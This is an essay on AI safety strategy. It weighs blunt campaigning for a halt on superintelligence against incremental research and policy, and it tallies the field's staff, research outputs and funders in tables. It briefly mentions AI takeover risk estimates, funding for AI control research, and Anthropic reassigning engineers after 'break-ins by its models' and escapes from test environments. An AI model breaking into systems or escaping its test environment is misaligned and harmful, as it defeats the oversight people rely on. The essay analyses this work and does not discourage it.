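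Signing a letter takes less effort than sponsoring an amendment, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the ban attracted about three-quarters as many supporters at Westminster as the call for regulation, which suggests that a large request doesn't frighten lawmakers away. That support didn't change the government's position, and ControlAI has had little access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters over about the same period, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

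### Saying what one believes

Soares thinks campaigners lose more by hiding their main concern than by stating it. In 2025, he described people who fear a race to superintelligence but talk to politicians about AI-assisted biological weapons because they expect that topic to be better received. He has found politicians quite willing to hear about superintelligence. He argues that talking about something else wastes the meeting, makes the speaker sound evasive, and turns people who would have agreed about the larger danger into opponents. If someone raises extinction as though it were embarrassing and gets nowhere, he doesn't consider that a fair test of speaking openly.

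His main example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares would have preferred a bill that openly addressed extinction. He recalls thinking that such a bill was less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Shlegeris replied that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. He attributes politicians' growing interest almost entirely to better AI. Soares answered that staffers had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and gave some of the credit to people who had spoken bluntly. Both relied largely on their own experience of politics, so the exchange doesn't settle how much courage contributes.

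In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, made the harsher accusation that for ten years the AI safety community had kept inventing clever alternatives to telling lawmakers and the public about extinction. He called this pattern "the Spectre" and blamed it on fear, a taste for sophisticated plans and the community's ties to AI companies. Policy experts had warned him that politicians couldn't be told about extinction, but he considers persuasion the easiest part of the job, since politicians don't want to die either. He thinks most of them have never heard about the danger.

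If the experts meant that politicians would refuse to listen, ControlAI's record refutes their warning. As the critic of the signatures pointed out, it doesn't show that evaluations, government institutes or modest policy work achieve less. The critic found only one speech by a signatory, and it drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, so incremental research had supplied some of the campaign's material. Alfour's other argument doesn't depend on results. He thinks that people who work on AI policy and believe AI may kill everyone are being dishonest if they don't make that belief clear. Someone can accept this argument and still ask for a smaller measure, such as a disclosure law.

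### Is political will the scarce resource?

CeSIA, a French think tank, has tried to show how rarely the subject comes up. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by its head, argues that companies and governments already know of many useful precautions but don't adopt them. He cites an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 35% for risk management, and a company that combined every rival's best practices would have scored 59%. He discloses that he runs an organisation that does the kind of work he recommends.

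He divides policymakers into four levels: those who know that serious people are worried, those who are convinced, those who actively push for safety, and those who push even when it somewhat harms their own interests. About a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums haven't reached the lowest level. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. He counted only about three at the highest level. If that doubling continued, half of Congress would have spoken about the subject within about fifteen months, though that would put them only at the start of his scale.

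CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that one contained the word "takeover" and 15 contained "superintelligence". These counts understate how many submissions mentioned losing control of AI. A commenter used Claude to read the submissions instead of searching for exact words, and found that 108 of them, still only 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA replied that only about nine described a danger to humanity's existence.

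He thinks politicians need to hear the same warning many times, from people who don't seem to be repeating each other. He cites research on deep canvassing, in which volunteers have ten-minute conversations on people's doorsteps. It shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, one of the best results for any method of persuasion. Half an hour with a minister's adviser probably won't do much either. Alfour, by contrast, claims that persuasion is the easy part, but both men conclude that far more people should be talking to politicians.

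To show what political will could achieve, the post cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover. He put it at about 45% if the world keeps trying about as hard as it does now to prevent one, and 7% if it slows AI development under a strong, enforced international agreement. He later raised the second number to 19%. These are one researcher's guesses. If they are right, most but not all of the benefit depends on politics, because researchers still have to use the time that a slowdown gives them.

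The post makes a better case for advocacy than for a treaty. Much of what its writer wants is modest, such as mandatory incident reports and outside evaluations. When a commenter doubted that existing precautions would be enough, the writer answered that people would find out by adopting them. A campaigner can therefore both use ControlAI's methods and hold Bailey's wall view.

### Reasons to ask for less

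Some critics doubt that a treaty is achievable. One reader of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* complained that Yudkowsky asks for a wider agreement than any that exists, during a war in Europe and tension over Taiwan, and leaves the details to others. The reader would have taken him more seriously if he had proposed something like New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, or the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI's draft agreement appeared the following month and supplied many of those details, but it still depends on world leaders becoming much more frightened than they are.

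Other critics think a ban might do harm. In the same discussion, someone who appeared to work at OpenAI declined to sign Tegmark's statement because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and because a prohibition would probably drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret. Tegmark prefers to settle definitions after people agree that they want a ban. That may be sensible for a petition, but the boundary matters a great deal in a treaty. MIRI sets the boundary so far below superintelligence that it would forbid training many models of a kind people already use. Ngo told Soares he thinks a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so he can't honestly tell politicians just to stop it. He compared such a demand to Iranian leftists' confident calls for the end of the Shah's regime.

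Campaigners themselves seem to feel the objection about credibility most. The head of CeSIA believes that international institutions invite his group partly because it looks like a serious technical organisation, and that purely activist groups can get only so far with them. He describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that named no specific risk, although most of them had signed a call for red lines on AI. They hoped to gain access without giving officials a reason to stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. He suggests that some groups should speak from inside institutions and others from outside. This would protect the insiders' access, but officials would hear the bluntest warnings from people they are used to ignoring.

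Modest requests can provoke a backlash too. SB 1047 contained little about extinction and still failed. A commenter on CeSIA's post gave the example of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers. When Bores ran for Congress, the AI industry openly campaigned against him and he lost, though by a smaller margin than expected, which the commenter found encouraging. Companies evidently fight small laws if they expect larger ones to follow, so campaigners can't avoid industry opposition just by asking for less.

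### Evidence from other causes

Advocates of large requests sometimes say that these make smaller ones look reasonable. Psychologists call this a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group that was more or less radical. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

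MIRI and ControlAI have a radical goal but pursue it through books, draft treaties and polite meetings, so the experiments give little reason to expect that their demands alone will make a disclosure law more popular. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, questioned before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This evidence has the same limitation as the experiments because the protests were highly disruptive, and a survey can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can.

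Bridge thinkers worry about the opposite, that a small reform will make people think the problem is being dealt with. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found some support for this in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered a carbon tax on its own, while others could also choose a cheaper scheme that would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. Fewer people supported the tax when the scheme was available. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the scheme would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

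An AI disclosure law could displace a treaty in the same way, by suggesting that a modest measure is enough. But it could also help bring about a treaty, since officials who have audited AI companies would know more about how to verify a halt. The carbon tax experiments couldn't capture this kind of benefit, because participants only compared two policies for a few minutes. On Greenblatt's later estimates, a strong agreement would lower the risk by 26 percentage points. A law that lowers it by a quarter of a point would then do more harm than good if it also cut the chance of such an agreement by more than about one percentage point. If it raised that chance by one point, its total benefit would be about twice its direct benefit. Nobody can measure an effect that small in advance, but the experiments suggest that the law's supporters could reduce the danger of displacing a treaty by saying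 openly that the law won't be enough.

### Two camps or two plans

Tegmark writes that the camp that wants to race safely tends to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while the camp that wants no race tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. A single country could adopt such standards without a treaty, so his anti-racing camp is wider than MIRI's position and includes people who would be satisfied with a strict national regulator.

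*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, replaces the camps with two plans people can work on. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. People can choose one without opposing the other, and the post argues that even someone with little hope for a halt should say publicly that it would be good. It proposes comparing an international stop with what will probably happen without one, whereas many people seem to compare it with an ideal in which a careful company or country uses its lead to make AI safe. The post also claims that Plan 1 gets much less money than Plan 2.

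One commenter saw a direct conflict, because someone who trusts alignment and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to race faster. Another listed reasons why sincere people might reject a halt even on the post's own test. A long pause could become unstable, it could create a stifling bureaucracy, and world leaders may not agree to one until somebody builds and shows them frightening demonstrations of what AI can do.

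The two plans seem compatible for most people outside AI companies. Someone can write evaluation standards, support a disclosure law and sign a call for a treaty, and none of these makes the others harder. The plans conflict when people have to build more powerful models to carry out Plan 2, or when they reassure politicians that modest measures are enough. Tegmark's question about racing helps identify the people building more powerful models, but it may also push outsiders who work on Plan 2 into an alliance they didn't choose.

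### The test of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, linked the change to competition. MIRI's argument predicts this behaviour, since a company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to somebody else. Anthropic's change also shows a limit of disclosure laws, which can force a company to publish its promises but not to keep making them.

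By September, some leaders of AI companies were asking for help to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay made a large goal more respectable to discuss, but the immediate result was an incremental measure.

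On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Its contents resemble what advocates of audit laws have been asking for. If small reforms ever displace larger ones in AI policy, the accord is a likely example, because politicians can now point to it when somebody proposes binding rules.

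Legislators were meanwhile considering much more. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. The British government rejected the idea in September, but its tone had changed greatly by the end of November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and needed international guardrails. He plans to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 and hopes its members will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). That week his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an interview that he was "incredibly worried" when asked about human extinction (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

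ControlAI can fairly say that experts had told it not to expect this conversation. Its staff had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over. But the warning Burnham read to the committee came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and he also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's welfare department. Blunt campaigning, patient technical work and a frightening event all came before his change of tone, and nothing he said shows which mattered most. The head of CeSIA had argued that a crisis leads to action only if someone has prepared politicians to recognise it. If that is right, all three contributed.

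Burnham's plan also shows that a change of tone is still far from a treaty. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose agreement MIRI considers essential. But Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

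## Where do the money and the people go?

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that far more money goes to making a race safer than to stopping it, but gives no figures. Rough figures exist for both money and people, though nobody collected them to settle this dispute.

### How many people work on AI safety?

According to the fullest recent count, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on other work, such as policy, governance research and advocacy. The same writer estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The writer found organisations with Google Search and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

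Readers objected that this count covers only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name, and many Chinese groups. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on relevant questions. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

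The headcount is most uncertain at AI companies. The technical list has 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Most of them work on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. Ngo disputes whether they count as safety staff, because he thinks much of this work made AI more capable. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The count could be close to hers or several times larger, depending on how strictly safety work is defined.

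Arb's review also groups papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025 under dozens of research agendas. The lists add up to 772 entries, with some outputs appearing more than once.

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models, mostly judged by their behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
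| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs, and conflicts between people's values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| AI designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Theory and safe design, the most clearly ambitious areas, together account for about 10% of the outputs. Adding the 77 outputs on reverse-engineering networks and on sparse autoencoders doubles that share, but it is debatable whether they all count as ambitious, because many people who worked on sparse autoencoders wanted a useful tool rather than a full explanation. Pragmatic interpretability had only three outputs, but the review stopped just before Google DeepMind announced its move in that direction.

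Theory looks even smaller in the staff list, which has eight people at active groups that specialise in agent foundations. The list gives each organisation a single label, so Anthropic's 40 technical safety staff are all listed under interpretability.

These counts favour research that is easy to see. Arb says its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write a paper about, and deliberately leaves out policy, misuse and standards. Arb spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose research the review covers, found that a language model seemed to have invented three of the titles listed for the company. Estimates of how many people work on a single agenda are even rougher. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website gives a range of 2 to 20 people for research on using weak models to supervise stronger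 ones.

### Who pays for it?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) keeps a running estimate of what philanthropists give. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
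| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The total more than triples in a year, but actual spending will rise less. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other, and multi-year grants count in full in the year a funder promises them. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on more than $130 million in grants that it said in June it was finalising but hadn't listed publicly by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a page that it has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

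Coefficient Giving's own figures, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), show the same growth. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. It says it is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors, who will need organisations large enough to use their money well.

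The field remains very dependent on one fortune. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round and is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, the other large SFF donor, has different priorities. He wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, and to fund examples of AI used well.

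SFF publishes every recommendation, so its giving is unusually easy to check. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 organisations by the work described on their websites, and attributed about $29 million of SFF's $34 million to AI. Since some organisations work on several causes, the true figure could be between $28 million and $31 million. Sorting by cause doesn't show whether a group's work is ambitious, such as seeking a treaty, or incremental, such as improving a benchmark.

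Governments and companies also provide money that Manifund's table leaves out. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) launched in July 2025, has £27 million and has chosen its first 60 grants. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so some company money reaches outside researchers through a government body. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

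No AI company publishes what it spends on its own safety work. If the 500 people in Arb's estimate cost $500,000 a year each, which is only a guess, companies together spend $250 million a year on them, not including chips. That would make companies at least the joint second-largest funder of AI safety, if product training counts as safety.

### Which grants are ambitious?

One way to sort grants is to call the work incremental if it would still help without a large breakthrough or agreement, and ambitious if it mostly wouldn't. Some grants are described too vaguely to classify.

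The items below include most of the largest ones that funders have described publicly. They also include more than $30 million in commitments reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and, for comparison, a small grant described in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Label | Reason to doubt the label |
|---|---|---|---|
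| Resolution, a new alignment research group | $160M | Unclear | "Rigorous" research could produce a general method or many small gains |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | Over $130M | Incremental | Nobody outside knows who receives them |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M for two years | Incremental | AI control may buy time for a larger solution |
| Epoch AI | $68M for three years | Incremental | Data on AI progress would also help people to negotiate a halt |
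| FAR.AI | Over $30M | Incremental | Part of it pays for fieldbuilding, which could serve any aim |
| The Alignment Project | £27M | Unclear | It consists of dozens of separate grants |
| An institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety | $10M | Ambitious | The mathematicians may choose modest problems |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 | Ambitious | Public concern could also help to pass a modest law |

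On these labels, incremental items total about $300 million and ambitious ones about $10 million. Resolution is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, and is led by Geoffrey Irving, a proponent of scalable oversight. If Resolution is looking for a general method, the ambitious total rises to $170 million. Wentworth might still object that scalable oversight can't work on a superintelligence, and so deny that the money brings a solution any closer.

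Even then, almost all the ambitious money would be paying for research. Campaigns for a halt hardly register.

### Is stopping the race short of money?

A footnote to the claim about funding in *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says that policy work doesn't automatically count as stopping the race, since much of it does little to prevent extinction. The author was unsure whether Open Philanthropy disliked the idea of a halt or whether funders felt uncomfortable going beyond the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme.

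Nobody publishes a total for campaigns to stop the race, but an estimated upper limit for 2026 is $214 million, or about 11% of all the money. That includes everything SFF and Astralis expect to give that year. Counting all of it is far too generous, because SFF funds plenty of ordinary research and Astralis mostly pays for safety work and cooperation in Asia and Europe. The estimate also includes the $50 million that ControlAI wants each year to pursue a ban, according to Pulse Augur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*, a machine-written summary of ControlAI's own post.

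The real gap is probably much wider. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, gave $7 million in grants that year, and the two largest went to a risk management centre and an academic association. PauseAI has published what it would do with more money, and its first scenario starts at €200,000. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was about 300 times that amount.

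Advocacy groups also employ a small share of the field's staff. In the 2025 count, PauseAI had 20 people, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had 10 each, and MIRI's advocacy side had 5, for a total of 45 out of about 1,100, or 4%. In the United States, Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that struggled to find funding, estimated that 56 people advocated AI governance measures and 203 researched them.

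So the claim holds up, with two qualifications. First, much of the remaining money isn't for making a race safer either. Epoch's data and BlueDot's courses may help both plans, and governance research could produce the rules for a treaty. Second, mixed funds include some work towards a halt. Coefficient has said it wants technology for verifying agreements to be developed, and a new German fund, with €50 million to give over three to seven years, lists international agreements among its subjects.

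The author also concluded that money for a halt does more good at the margin, even for people who put more hope in the other plan. If returns are logarithmic, this follows unless the other plan is much more promising. If other work gets eight times as much money, the next dollar does more good when spent on a halt, unless doubling the spending on a halt would achieve less than an eighth as much as doubling the spending on everything else. Someone could easily think it would achieve that little, because lawmakers' signatures are easy to get, while a treaty depends on governments, and grants can't secure their agreement. The returns may also not be logarithmic. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* calls movement-building "badly neglected", but the paper is a request for money, and neglect alone doesn't show that a movement would succeed.

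### What decides where the money goes?

Donors have more money than their staff can find and investigate grants for. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 people handling the $1.85 billion, or roughly $13 million each. In May 2026 a member of Coefficient's AI staff wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million.

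Grantmakers can renew a successful group's grant quickly, but creating a new group takes far longer because somebody has to identify a gap, decide what kind of organisation would fill it, find a founder and help that person start. A shortage of grantmaking staff therefore favours existing groups with results to show. Coefficient says it is moving towards the slower kind of grant, and in September it invited founders of new organisations to apply for anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

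One commenter, who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, found this hard to believe and named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's grantmaker gave several reasons why a good group might lack money. It might want other donors, have extra projects that are worthwhile but not as good as the alternatives, have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting in the queue. A funding gap therefore doesn't mean that grantmakers have rejected the work.

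Funders also find research easier to judge than advocacy. A research group can show them papers, while an advocate who briefs a minister may never learn whether the meeting mattered. The head of CeSIA adds that research seems safer to fund, because a failed project wastes money but a failed campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue. He also thinks grantmakers are wrong to treat a second group with the same message as redundant, because he believes officials need to hear a warning repeatedly.

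Campaigners face an extra obstacle in 2026. The company that runs SFF's grant process says it won't recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were disputed. This caution makes sense when one group's conduct can damage others, but it adds delay and uncertainty for the people who ask for the most. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest donor in Manifund's table, has a more obvious conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in a company whose work a halt would stop.

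Comparing budgets also exaggerates the difference between kinds of work. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and researchers who can run them have offers from AI companies. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. Theorists and campaigners cost less, so ambitious work gets a smaller share of the money than of the people, even if funders value both kinds of work equally.

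### Who gets hired, and which ideas spread?

In 2024 MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, published a study of what technical safety teams needed, based on interviews with 31 people. It described three types of researcher. Connectors turn abstract ideas into a new line of research, iterators run experiments that advance an existing one, and amplifiers are good at managing people and projects and know enough of the science. Teams mostly wanted iterators, and growing teams also wanted amplifiers. Connectors were in less demand because a team usually has an agenda already.

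This makes sense for each team, but it can leave the field short of people who start something new. Someone who wants a job has good reason to become an iterator. A wall thinker might not see this as a problem, since iterators produce the steady improvements that the wall needs.

Wentworth argued in 2024 that the median researcher in a field largely determines which ideas spread. If the best tenth of a field can see that a popular method is flawed but everyone else can't, papers that use it will still collect most of the citations, because the other nine-tenths write most of the papers and recommend most of the reading. He cited sciences in which weak statistics stayed common long after some people had complained about them.

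Judging by the staff counts, the typical person in AI safety is new to the field. If about 400 people worked in it in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, at least 700 of the 1,100, or 64%, had been there for three years or less. Training programmes are adding more newcomers, and one forum writer expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 alone, around twice the 2025 staff count. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so these newcomers aren't weak, but most have had little time to study arguments such as Soares's.

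However, a few grantmakers control most of the money in AI safety, so a minority can get support for an unpopular idea by persuading the right person. Coefficient approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after first discussing it, and a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. So Wentworth's mechanism probably affects what people read and discuss more than it affects which large projects exist.

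Status influences people at every level of seniority. Under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one commenter listed reasons why somebody might avoid campaigning for a halt without having weighed the arguments, including a desire for wealth, fear of looking weird to friends, and a wish for some control over great events. The commenter thought the wish for control would be harder to overcome than the fear of looking weird, and proposed giving people something important to do instead of arguing with their motives. Another replied that too few people admit how much of the relevant power belongs to those who don't sincerely support either plan. Neither could measure any of this, and the first commenter had met people who understood the whole case for pessimism and still found it unconvincing.

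Surveys suggest that the field's leaders would allocate money and people differently. When organisers of a summit on existential security asked AI safety leaders about priorities in February 2026, advocacy, policy and governance ranked highest. The people at one summit may not be typical, and those three categories include both ambitious work, such as a campaign for a ban, and incremental work, such as a modest rule on reporting accidents. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with a field in which technical staff outnumber advocates by more than seven to one.

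### Is unglamorous work neglected?

Bailey's complaint was partly that people overlook dull jobs. The figures support him better for some jobs than for others.

Evaluations as a whole aren't neglected. They account for nearly a quarter of the outputs in Arb's review, and the organisations labelled as evaluators in the staff count have about 100 people. But these numbers mostly reflect new tests. Neither source counts the people who repair old tests or check that two laboratories run a test the same way. Arb leaves out standards, and the only organisation in the staff count whose main business is "standards" has two people. Bailey's own job therefore barely appears in the data, perhaps because hardly anyone does it or only because nobody has counted the people who do.

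Security looked neglected until recently, at least outside the companies. The staff count lists 21 people at organisations it labels as AI security. In August 2026, after the break-ins by its models, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, seven times as many people as the count found at the outside security groups. Some of these engineers will do work unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the size of the move suggests that Anthropic came to think it had too few people on these jobs.

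It also shows how quickly a company can correct this kind of neglect. Anthropic could reassign engineers it already employed instead of training new ones or waiting for the work to become fashionable. A small non-profit doesn't have a pool of engineers to draw on in this way. SFF is trying to attract people to another part of the problem by offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival AI companies would check each other for security failures, such as leaks and escapes from test environments.

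The evidence of neglect is strongest for administration and management. Coefficient extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs in May because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than it planned. It says generalist posts can suit recent graduates, but it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. A reader complained that organisations plead for help, thousands of clever people apply, and nearly all get rejected. Both accounts can be true if training programmes mostly produce researchers and the vacancies are for managers and administrators.

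SFF's 2026 process caused delays and confusion, according to its chief executive, and some projects that evaluators had wanted to fund missed out. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions by the end of the summer on two calls for research proposals, one of them on interpretability, but had not announced any winners by November. Delays like these hurt both sides of the dispute, because treaty campaigns and teams maintaining benchmarks both need funders to review their applications and send the money.
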